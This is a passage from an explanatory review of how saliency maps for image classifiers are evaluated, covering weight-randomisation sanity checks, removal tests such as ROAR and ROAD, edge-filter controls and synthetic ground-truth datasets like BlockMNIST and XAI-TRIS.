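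To calibrate these measures, they compared saliency maps for 50 ImageNet pictures against random noise. All four measures came out within 0.005 of zero, so values well above zero indicate shared structure. But they set no numerical threshold for passing, and they based their verdicts on both the measures and visual inspection.

### Which methods passed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Their maps changed as more of the model's layers were randomised and when the model was trained on randomised labels. With randomised labels, the areas Grad-CAM highlighted became more disconnected.

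Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure, though. By SSIM, its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, and two smooth maps can match closely within the small windows SSIM compares even if they differ overall.

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test because their maps hardly changed on any of the networks, whether the researchers randomised the layers cumulatively or one at a time. The clearest example is a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of the same network with completely random weights.

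In the label test, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly. But for a handwritten 0, the map for the network trained on shuffled labels still had positive scores across most of the digit, which a viewer could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

A method can also pass the weight test and still produce maps that show edges. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that randomising the model's weights changes SmoothGrad's map of a bird a great deal, but the new map looks like the output of a noisy edge filter rather than pure noise.

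### The same outline with different signs

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. In the absolute maps, the shape of the same bird was still visible after many layers of Inception v3 had been randomised, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity reflected this. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

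Both results can hold for the same pair of maps. Suppose five pixels have brightness values from 1 to 5, and every gradient is either 1 or −1. The table shows gradient times input for a trained network and a random one.

| Brightness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1 | −2 | 3 | −4 | 5 |
| Random network | 1 | 2 | −3 | 4 | 5 |

The rank correlation between the two rows is exactly 0 for signed values and exactly 1 for absolute values. Randomising the weights changed which pixels count for or against the class, but not which pixels are bright in an absolute-value map.

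People looking for edges in a saliency map usually look at absolute scores, which stay similar after randomisation. The outline of the bird appears because the method multiplies by the image, so it isn't evidence that the network learned to use outlines. The edge ratio also uses absolute scores, so it has the same weakness. A high ratio for an Integrated Gradients map means little unless the same network with random weights has a clearly lower ratio.

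*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper that preceded the full study, reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. The signed measure answers part of this objection. Sundararajan and Taly responded to the paper with the MNIST measurements described earlier. When they left out the black pixels, the absolute correlation between the trained and randomised networks' maps levelled off at about 0.4, roughly what multiplication by the image alone produces.

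They also showed positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. For the trained network, whole strokes of a digit had the same sign. For the randomised networks, the strokes broke up, and parts of an 8 flipped from positive to negative. The randomised networks' scores also added up to almost zero, because their output for the original label had fallen to almost zero. Rescaling each map to full brightness hides this drop. They don't claim that their findings make the method trustworthy, and they accept that people look at the pictures rather than the underlying scores.

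### Pictures with only one thing to highlight

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network's output depends on that digit, and the correct maps for a random and a trained network may look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can therefore fail the weight test because of the images used in the test. They suspect a similar problem with ImageNet, where many photographs show a single object in the centre.

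They designed tasks in which a trained network should highlight something different from what a random one does:

- **Half digits:** The network learned to tell complete MNIST digits from digits whose bottom half was missing.
- **Added shapes:** Some digits had a rectangle or an empty circle added to the picture. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy.
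- **Paired photographs:** Each image combined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the picture from one group of classes determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly between the random and trained networks in all three tasks. In the task with the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both pictures. The plain gradient behaved similarly, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation based on this test.

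Their examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to learning. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that trained convolutional layers affect which parts of the image the method recovers. But the evidence consists of example maps and concerns which object they highlight. A map could correctly leave out the baboon and still show the espresso with the same lines as a random network's map, in which case learning would determine where the map is bright but wouldn't explain why it shows outlines there.

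### What remains when only the top layers are random

When the weight test has randomised the top half of a network, the bottom half still contains everything it learned. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, write such a network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the part that is still trained and g is the random part. If φ doesn't respond to some pixel, then f can't respond to it either, whatever g does. A faithful method must give that pixel a score of zero both before and after the randomisation, which makes the two maps more alike.

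They showed this with relevance propagation on VGG-16, randomising every layer from layer 12 upwards. Both before and after randomisation, the surface of a lake, skin and grass had low scores, while the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers stood out. Applying relevance propagation to the sum of the activations at layer 12 gave a related pattern, so much of the pattern was already present in the layers that had not been randomised.

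Regions with strong activations also usually continue to dominate the map, because strong activations tend to stay influential when weights are random. Suppose two groups contain equally many units, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. A unit above them sums all these activations using random, normally distributed weights. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding it, according to Binder and colleagues' theorem.

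Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it back afterwards, preserve even more. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the end of a ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their original values. The relevance map also hardly changed, because most of the relevance came through the skip connection. A large change in the map would be a fault when the output changes so little.

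These arguments weaken conclusions drawn from the intermediate steps of the test. They apply less to the last step, when no trained layer remains. Guided backpropagation's map of the bone X-ray was still the same at that step, so its failure doesn't depend on some layers still being trained.

### Why noisy maps do well

Noise gives a method an unfair advantage in the weight test. For two windows A and B, SSIM includes the factor

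(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. With variances of 0.02 and C = 0.0009, identical windows give 1 and unrelated ones give 0.02. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration has the same implication, since it put the similarity between a real map and random noise at almost exactly zero.

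Noise can also hide an outline that remains after randomisation. Suppose 10% of a map's variance comes from an outline that every network produces, and the rest is noise that differs between networks. The correlation between the trained and random maps is then 0.1, so the method seems to pass the randomisation test. If averaging over 50 noisy copies of the image reduced the noise variance by a factor of 50, the correlation would rise to 0.85 because little besides the outline would remain. A similar effect may explain the edges in SmoothGrad's randomised maps.

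Binder and colleagues found that the weight test and a test on the trained network rank saliency methods differently. They blurred the 30 highest-scored regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured how far the class probability fell, using three architectures. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This result only partly supports the better-scoring methods, because blurring a flat region changes almost nothing, so the test favours maps that mark edges, whether or not those maps depend on what the network has learned.

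Binder and colleagues don't dispute that a saliency map should respond to the model's weights. They recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomisation changes the map, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Repaired versions of the weight test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to correct for both problems. They first randomised the layers from the bottom up instead of the top down, which removes the trained edge filters in the early layers at once. In either order, randomising a single layer reduced accuracy on ImageNet to about 0.1%, the chance level. But the maps changed faster from the bottom up, and those from guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule no longer seemed almost unaffected by the weights.

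Their Smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it. This greatly increased the similarity between original and randomised maps for the gradient and SmoothGrad, but barely increased it for guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule, so part of the gradient's good result had come from noise. Noise explains only a small part of the differences between methods, though, because the largest gap in SSIM shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

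The Efficient version does not compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into 100 bins, computes the entropy of this histogram, and measures the relative increase after complete randomisation:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

An increase from 2 to 3 gives a score of 0.5. Higher scores are considered better, on the assumption that a random network should produce a less orderly map. This version of the test ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient methods, reversing the original order.

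Like the concentration measures, histogram entropy does not depend on where the scores are in the image, so it is a poor measure of whether a map emphasises edges. If a map kept its outline after randomisation but gained background noise, its entropy could rise and the map could count as sensitive to the weights.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliably each version responds to small and large disturbances, on a scale from 0 to 1. In each of the 16 settings, at least one repaired version beat the original, though often narrowly. Scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 for the Efficient version and from 0.52 to 0.69 for the original. Purely random maps, which should always come last, sometimes ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or the ε-rule of relevance propagation.

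Every method they tested changed to some degree, so they conclude that all of them pass a test of whether the weights have any effect. That includes guided backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' test. The verdicts differ mainly because requiring some change is much less strict than requiring a substantial one, and the less strict test isn't very informative when an outline stays visible throughout.

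### The test in recent work

Researchers still widely use the weight test. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applies it to five methods on a ResNet-50 and adds a check that shuffles the image's pixels instead of randomising the weights.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which randomising the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 barely changed the maps from a new method called SplitLRP. Maps made before and after randomisation had a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00. The plain gradient's maps changed far more. All the convolutional layers kept their trained weights, so the result shows that SplitLRP maps hardly depend on the final layers, where the network combines evidence into class scores. The maps could still depend on what the convolutional layers learned.

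*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares saliency maps from before and after complete randomisation. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the randomised maps from one form of relevance propagation had an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 and a HOG similarity of 0.469 with the originals. For the ε-rule on VGG-16, the figures were 0.341 and 0.457. Outline-like structure can therefore survive randomisation in both a modern transformer and an older convolutional network.

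The paper also compares the paths by which scores travel back through the trained and random networks. It treats each backward pass as a probability distribution over paths and measures the distance between the two networks' distributions. This distance was about as large as that between two unrelated random networks, even where the maps stayed similar. The backward calculation had therefore changed completely, but adding up its paths at each pixel removed much of the difference, so a viewer who sees only the map would miss much of it.

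### What a fail and a pass each show

A method clearly fails this test if its map stays the same after every layer is randomised. The pattern in the map then doesn't depend on what the network learned, at least for the images tested and the way the map was displayed. If guided backpropagation outlines a dog, that isn't evidence that the network learned to recognise dogs by their outlines. The network may still do so, because trained and random networks can rely on the same pixels, but the map can't show whether it does.

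Passing these tests shows only that the weights affect the map. A program could use the weights to seed a random number generator and output the random values as a map. Its maps would change completely in both tests but explain nothing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore goes too far when it says that the low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation suggests the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

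A saliency method can pass the randomisation test even if the edges in its maps come from the architecture. The gradient of the one-layer network described earlier changes with the filter's weights, yet with almost any random filter it varies only around steps in brightness. A measure of overall similarity can miss this, because two maps can give the same edges quite different scores. Testing whether the edges come from learning requires comparing how strongly maps from the trained and randomised models favour edges, as well as how similar the maps are.

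## Do highlighted pixels matter more than those picked by an edge filter?

A saliency map can depend on a network's weights and still highlight pixels that hardly affect the output. Removal tests check for this by deleting the highest-scored pixels and measuring how much the classifier's performance drops. An edge filter can serve as the control. If deleting the pixels it picks lowers performance just as much, the saliency map is no better than a fixed formula at finding the pixels that matter.

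### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test replaces pixels with a filler, such as grey, starting with the highest-scored ones, and records the class probability along the way. The result is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed, and a smaller area indicates a better map. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scored pixels first, so a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed both tests in their paper on RISE, and *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) adapts them to networks that locate objects.

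Suppose a deletion test on two maps of the same photograph gives these probabilities:

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Map A does better because the probability collapses as soon as its top quarter of pixels is gone.

Some researchers remove the lowest-scored pixels first, so a good map keeps the probability high for as long as possible. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) calls this version "deletion" too, although a larger area under the curve is better in this case. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the order of removal is the same.

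### An edge filter in a deletion test

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested a Sobel edge filter with both orders of pixel removal. They compared it with the gradient, gradient times input, Deep Taylor Decomposition and DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, using a CIFAR-10 network with 86% accuracy. They replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

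When the highest-scored pixels were removed first, the Sobel filter ranked low. Gradient times input did best when removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, and DeepSHAP did best when they were replaced with random colours. When the lowest-scored pixels were removed first, the order was nearly reversed. The Sobel filter and Deep Taylor Decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last.

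Tomsett and colleagues attribute the Sobel filter's success to the large, even areas that it scores low. Painting those areas with an average colour removes little that helps tell the classes apart. Painting over an edge with that colour changes the edge's contrast without removing it, so tests that use the average colour understate the importance of edge pixels. Random colours destroy more of the edge, and the filter did better with them when its highest-scored pixels were replaced first.

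Gradient times input and DeepSHAP were also at a disadvantage because they give some pixels negative scores. Removing the lowest-scoring pixels first therefore removed the strongest evidence against the class, rather than the pixels with scores near zero.

The ranking of methods also varied a lot from image to image. On a scale where 1 means every image gives the same ranking and 0 means chance agreement, no setting scored above 0.48. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. A method that ranks best on average may therefore give a poor map for a particular image.

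### Images unlike any seen in training

A photograph with thousands of grey dots looks like nothing in the training set, so the class probability may fall because the picture is strange rather than because it has lost useful pixels. Changing the filler doesn't solve the problem. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that black filler makes unnatural patches, while blurring keeps the coarse structure but still shifts the picture away from the training data. Even when the output changes little, the network may have computed it differently than for the full image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that neither curve would show this.

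In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures degraded in the same way reached 63.53%. The degraded pictures still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the original network could not use it.

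Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scored pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from random weights and measures its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the saliency method scores.

They first tried the method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class. They ranked the features as badly as possible, with the 12 uninformative ones on top, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

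The same example shows a weakness of retraining. All 16 features share one source of noise, so a linear model fitted to them will generally use the 12 uninformative features to cancel that noise in the other four. The original model did rely on those 12 features, and some of its loss of accuracy was real. ROAR measures how much information about the class is left in the pictures, not what the original model used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one that produced the maps, but argue that a drop in accuracy very likely means the removed pixels were informative to the original model too.

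### ROAR with a Sobel control

The main experiment used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by saliency score, by a Sobel edge filter or at random, removed the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trained five networks for each setting. They also ran the opposite test, keeping only the top-ranked pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent. A better ranking gives lower accuracy when the top pixels are removed and higher accuracy when only those pixels are kept.

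| Ranking | ImageNet, top 50% removed | ImageNet, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Food 101, top 90% removed | ImageNet, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 76.7 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
| Random | 69.1 | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 | 63.6 |
| Sobel filter | 71.6 | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 | 65.8 |
| Gradient | 71.0 | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 | 67.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.0 | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 | 70.4 |
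| Guided backpropagation | 71.2 | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 | 71.0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 41.6 | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 | 63.3 |
| VarGrad | 39.2 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 53.4 |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that the three basic methods (the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) are no better than the Sobel filter, and worse than choosing pixels at random. In their full results, however, guided backpropagation did slightly better than the Sobel filter when up to half of the pixels were removed. Removing the pixels it chose lowered accuracy more in eight of nine comparisons, though never by more than 1.7 percentage points. With 70% or 90% removed, it lowered accuracy less than the Sobel filter on all three datasets. Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy less than the Sobel filter in all 15 comparisons. On ImageNet, the results for the gradient and the Sobel filter were within one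 percentage point of each other at every level of removal.

Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad beat both controls by a wide margin. Squared SmoothGrad differs from ordinary SmoothGrad only in squaring each score before averaging over noisy copies of the image (15 in this test). The table shows the versions based on the gradient. Applying ordinary SmoothGrad to the gradient or Integrated Gradients did not improve on either method alone.

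The basic methods failed partly because their scores can be negative. Ranking pixels from highest to lowest score puts strongly negative ones last, even though they may matter to the decision. Squaring the scores before ranking moved the basic methods slightly ahead of random removal. Random removal did more damage than the Sobel filter in 14 of 15 comparisons, so the squared maps should be slightly ahead of the filter too.

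The results differ when the top-ranked pixels are kept instead of removed. With only the top 10% kept, all three basic methods beat the Sobel filter on every dataset. On Birdsnap they reached 57.5% to 62.6%, compared with 44.8% for the filter. VarGrad, clearly one of the best methods when pixels were removed, did worse than random on ImageNet. Hooker and colleagues set this test aside because most methods scored within a narrow range. The range is narrow when half or more of the pixels are kept, but with 10% kept, the saliency methods ranged from 47.8% to 65.4% on Birdsnap.

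Oddly, networks trained on the lowest-scored tenth of pixels from Integrated Gradients did almost as well on Birdsnap (60.3% accuracy) as those trained on the highest-scored tenth (62.6%), and both did much better than those trained on a random tenth (about 38%). The lowest tenth contains strong negative scores, which may explain some of this, but the positions of the kept pixels can also reveal the class.

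### What the shape of the holes reveals

A retrained network can learn to recognise the filler and infer the class from the shape of the gaps. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of classifying images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good saliency map marks the object, so the test deletes it, but the position of the gap still reveals the class. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the good map gets a bad score.

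One experiment measured this leak on real pictures by training a ResNet-18 only on CIFAR-10 masks, which recorded which pixels the test would delete but not their colours. Accuracy reached almost 80% for masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, compared with about 85% for full images.

They describe the problem with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the picture after filling, then

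I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The last is the information the mask adds beyond what is in the filled picture. If the filler is easy to spot, the picture already reveals the mask, so the last term is zero and nothing offsets the information the mask leaks.

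Removing the pixels picked by an edge filter is likely to leave an object's shape visible. For example, replacing a dog's outline with a uniform colour draws the same outline in that colour. This may be why removing pixels picked by a Sobel filter lowered accuracy less than removing random ones, though Hooker and colleagues did not test this explanation.

As a remedy, Rong and colleagues propose ROAD (remove and debias), which fills in missing pixels in a way that is hard to spot. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all missing pixels together.

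This made the results much more consistent. Removing the highest-scored pixels first and removing the lowest-scored first each gave a ranking of eight methods. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed filler and 0.61 with the new one. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders), so ROAD leaves retraining out, which cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

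ROAD also changes how the methods rank. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, ordinary SmoothGrad came first, and squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad came last. Those two variants led by a large margin in ROAR, but that lead may therefore not hold for other datasets and fillers.

ROAD still does not remove an edge completely. In the earlier example, each row of pixels has the values 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90, and the Sobel filter responds at the third and fourth columns. If those columns are deleted, ROAD's equations, without the noise, fill them with 36.7 and 63.3. The sharp step becomes a ramp, but a network can still detect that a dark area meets a bright one. So an edge map may score low in this test because ROAD failed to remove the edge.

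*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* also weakens the case for ROAD. It reports that, across a wider range of networks and datasets, ROAD's rankings are no more consistent than those of simple baselines.

### Why smooth maps do well after retraining

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. In CIFAR-10, the correlation between direct neighbours is 0.89, according to Rong and colleagues. Deleting isolated pixels therefore removes little information, because a retrained network can use the pixels next to them. Deleting a whole region removes those neighbours as well.

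Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed the difference with two rankings that ignore both the model and the picture. One deletes random single pixels, and the other deletes a random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy of retrained networks on CUB-200, a set of bird pictures.

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
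| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is a far better "explanation", although both are meaningless.

They then smoothed real saliency maps, either with a Gaussian blur or by replacing each score with the highest score nearby. Neither operation uses the model, so neither can add information about it. Across three datasets, nine maps and three removal rates, the blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78, though the gains were often small. Among the unsmoothed maps, differences in smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

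Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) had seen the same effect with their own method, InputIBA, in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. InputIBA did slightly worse than Grad-CAM in a ROAR test on CIFAR-10. They suspected that Grad-CAM's smoother maps gave it the advantage, and the gap closed when they smoothed their own maps.

This bias makes the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues observed that the two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Some of their lead over the Sobel filter may come from deleting compact regions instead of thin lines. The two methods could still be better at finding the object, which a random rectangle often misses. A blurred edge map would be a fairer control than a sharp one.

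Removal tests without retraining can instead favour scattered maps. Like Herdt and colleagues' smoother networks, two other ways of smoothing DeepLIFT maps in *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) worsened the deletion score, by 16.2% and 44.2%. This is probably because replacing scattered pixels disrupts the network over the whole image, while replacing a compact patch leaves the rest intact. The μFidelity measure, which also works without retraining, favours fine detail too. A scattered map can therefore do well in one removal test and badly in another while being equally faithful to the network.

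### Edge-filter controls in recent tests

Few removal tests from 2025 and 2026 include an edge filter. Song and colleagues use a squared Sobel map as one of their controls, but they aim to examine ROAR and ROAD and do not conclude which saliency methods beat the Sobel map. Other recent papers compare their maps only with random removal or other saliency methods.

Random removal can be an easy or a hard control to beat, depending on the pictures. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM clearly beat it, with an area under the deletion curve of 0.081 against 0.211 (lower is better). The paper takes this as confirmation that the network relies on the highlighted region. But Grad-CAM highlights a connected region while the control deletes scattered pixels, so another smooth map, such as a blob in the centre, might have done equally well.

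On pictures of diseased leaves, random removal did better than saliency maps in the deletion test. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports deletion areas, where lower is better, of 0.34 to 0.36 for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ and 0.225 for the random control. The paper attributes this to the leaf filling most of the frame and showing signs of disease all over, so plenty of evidence is left after a compact region is removed. Both saliency methods did slightly better than the control at insertion, with 0.925 and 0.932 compared with 0.902.

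*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) also uses random masking as its only control that ignores the model. All the saliency methods in that test, including Grad-CAM and RISE, did better than random.

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) changed the path that Integrated Gradients follows so that coarse structure appears before fine detail. They compared their method with nine others using insertion, deletion, ROAR and ROAD. It had the best ROAD score on all three networks, and Blur Integrated Gradients, which starts from a blurred copy of the image, came second each time. They say Blur Integrated Gradients tends to mark mainly the boundaries of objects. Running a Sobel filter through the same test would have shown how close a method can get to that second-place score just by marking edges.

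## Do saliency maps find features whose importance is known in advance?

Removal tests estimate which pixels matter by damaging ordinary photographs. Researchers can avoid this damage by creating their own pictures and deciding in advance where to put the information about the class. A good map should score that region above the rest, and an edge filter shows how well a map can do on this test by marking only sharp boundaries.

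### A digit next to a patch of lines

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image is two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square patch of straight and slanted lines unrelated to the class. The digit is on top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Trained networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking the block with the lines left almost every prediction unchanged.

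Yet the gradient maps of a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network highlighted both blocks. A second experiment suggests that this depended on what the networks had learned, not just on the presence of lines. When the digit was on top in every image, the gradient maps highlighted only the digit, although the lower block still contained the same lines.

Shah and colleagues call the effect feature leakage, because the gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They show it with images made of ten numbers. One of the first five numbers is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are 0. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every image correctly, and its derivative is 1 for all five, even though four of them are 0. They prove that very wide networks with one hidden layer can have the same pattern, with equal gradients in the first five places and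 zero gradients in the other five, and they also find it in trained networks.

These gradients are correct derivatives, because raising any of the four empty numbers would change the output. They are misleading only if a viewer takes them to show where the evidence is in this image. The check on BlockMNIST is also coarse, because it recorded the predicted class and not the logit. When a network is almost certain, the logit can fall somewhat without changing the predicted class, so the lines may have had some influence.

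When networks were trained adversarially, on images altered slightly to mislead them, their saliency maps highlighted only the digit even when its position varied. Shah and colleagues found a similar difference on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet by training new networks on only part of each image. When they kept less than 40% of the pixels, those with the smallest gradients gave better accuracy than those with the largest, but the reverse was true for gradients from adversarially trained networks. This test has the usual weaknesses of retraining, including sensitivity to how the kept pixels are arranged.

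The grid pointing game combines ordinary photographs into a mosaic, so the rough location of the important features is also known in advance. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) used a version with two pictures of the target class and two of other classes. Integrated Gradients mostly scored close to 0.5, the level of chance, and no method did well on every measure.

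### Two meanings of importance

Even when we know where the class information is, which pixels a map should highlight depends on the standard of importance. By the standard of reliance, a pixel is important if changing it changes the output. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023; XAI stands for explainable AI) uses another standard, by which a feature is important only if it is statistically associated with the class, so that its value alone helps to predict the class.

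The two standards disagree about suppressors. A suppressor has no association with the class by itself but helps a model to cancel noise in other features. Wilming and colleagues give an example with two features, where z is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and η is a random disturbance:

x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

For instance, x₁ could be the brightness of an object, x₂ the brightness of the wall behind it, and η the lighting. The model S(x) = x₁ − x₂ removes the effect of the lighting and recovers z exactly.

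| Class z | Lighting η | Object x₁ | Wall x₂ | Output x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The wall has the same brightness for both classes, so it cannot predict the class on its own. But changing its brightness from 3 to 0 in the second row raises the output from −1 to 2 and flips the predicted class. The gradient gives the two features scores of 1 and −1, which are equal in size. A map that highlights the wall is therefore correct if it is read as showing which features the model relies on, but wrong if it is read as showing which features are associated with the class.

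The appropriate standard depends on what the map is for. A developer who wants to know which changes to the image would alter the output needs to know which features the model relies on. A doctor who takes a highlighted area of tissue as a sign of disease is assuming that the area is associated with the disease, so a highlighted suppressor would mislead the doctor even if the map described the model perfectly.

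Removal tests measure reliance, so they reward maps that highlight suppressors. Wilming and colleagues show this for a version of the example in which both features are noisy. With noise of standard deviation s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c between the two noises, removing the suppressor from the best linear model increases the expected squared error by

α²c²s₁², where α² = 1 / (1 + (cs₁/s₂)²)

This increase is above zero whenever the noises are correlated. For s₁ = s₂ = 1 and c = 0.8, it is 0.39, compared with 1.12 for removing the informative feature.

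It is less clear how often suppressors matter in real images. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many methods gave importance to suppressors in simulations with linear data. These included relevance propagation and SHAP, a family of methods that divide the model's output among the features. The paper adds that the size of the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between applications.

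### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, applied the association standard to images. They made 64 × 64 pixel pictures containing T-shaped and L-shaped tetrominoes, the four-block pieces known from the game Tetris. In three of the four tasks, each picture is a weighted sum:

image = α × shape + (1 − α) × background

In the fourth task, the shape darkens or brightens the background by multiplication. The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a grey ImageNet photograph. In smoothed noise, neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can use the background pixels next to a shape (suppressors) to estimate and cancel the noise on the shape.

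The researchers trained linear classifiers, fully connected networks and small convolutional networks, and adjusted α until average accuracy reached at least 80%. The table gives the settings and accuracies for the smoothed background.

| Task | Difference between the classes | α | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | T near the top left, or L near the bottom right | 0.02 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
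| MULT | Same as LIN, but multiplied into the background | 0.04 | 89.2% | 98.5% |
| RIGID | T or L, at any position and in any of four rotations | 0.375 | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| XOR | T and L both present, with the same sign or opposite signs | 0.1 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Clark and colleagues compared sixteen saliency methods with four control maps: a Sobel filter, a Laplace filter, random scores and the image itself. They took the absolute values of the scores and used three measures of how well each map matched the pixels of the shapes. Importance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that lies on those pixels. The earth mover's score is based on how far the map's scores would have to move to cover the shapes evenly. Precision is the share of the k highest-scored pixels that fall on the shapes, where k is the number of pixels in the shapes.

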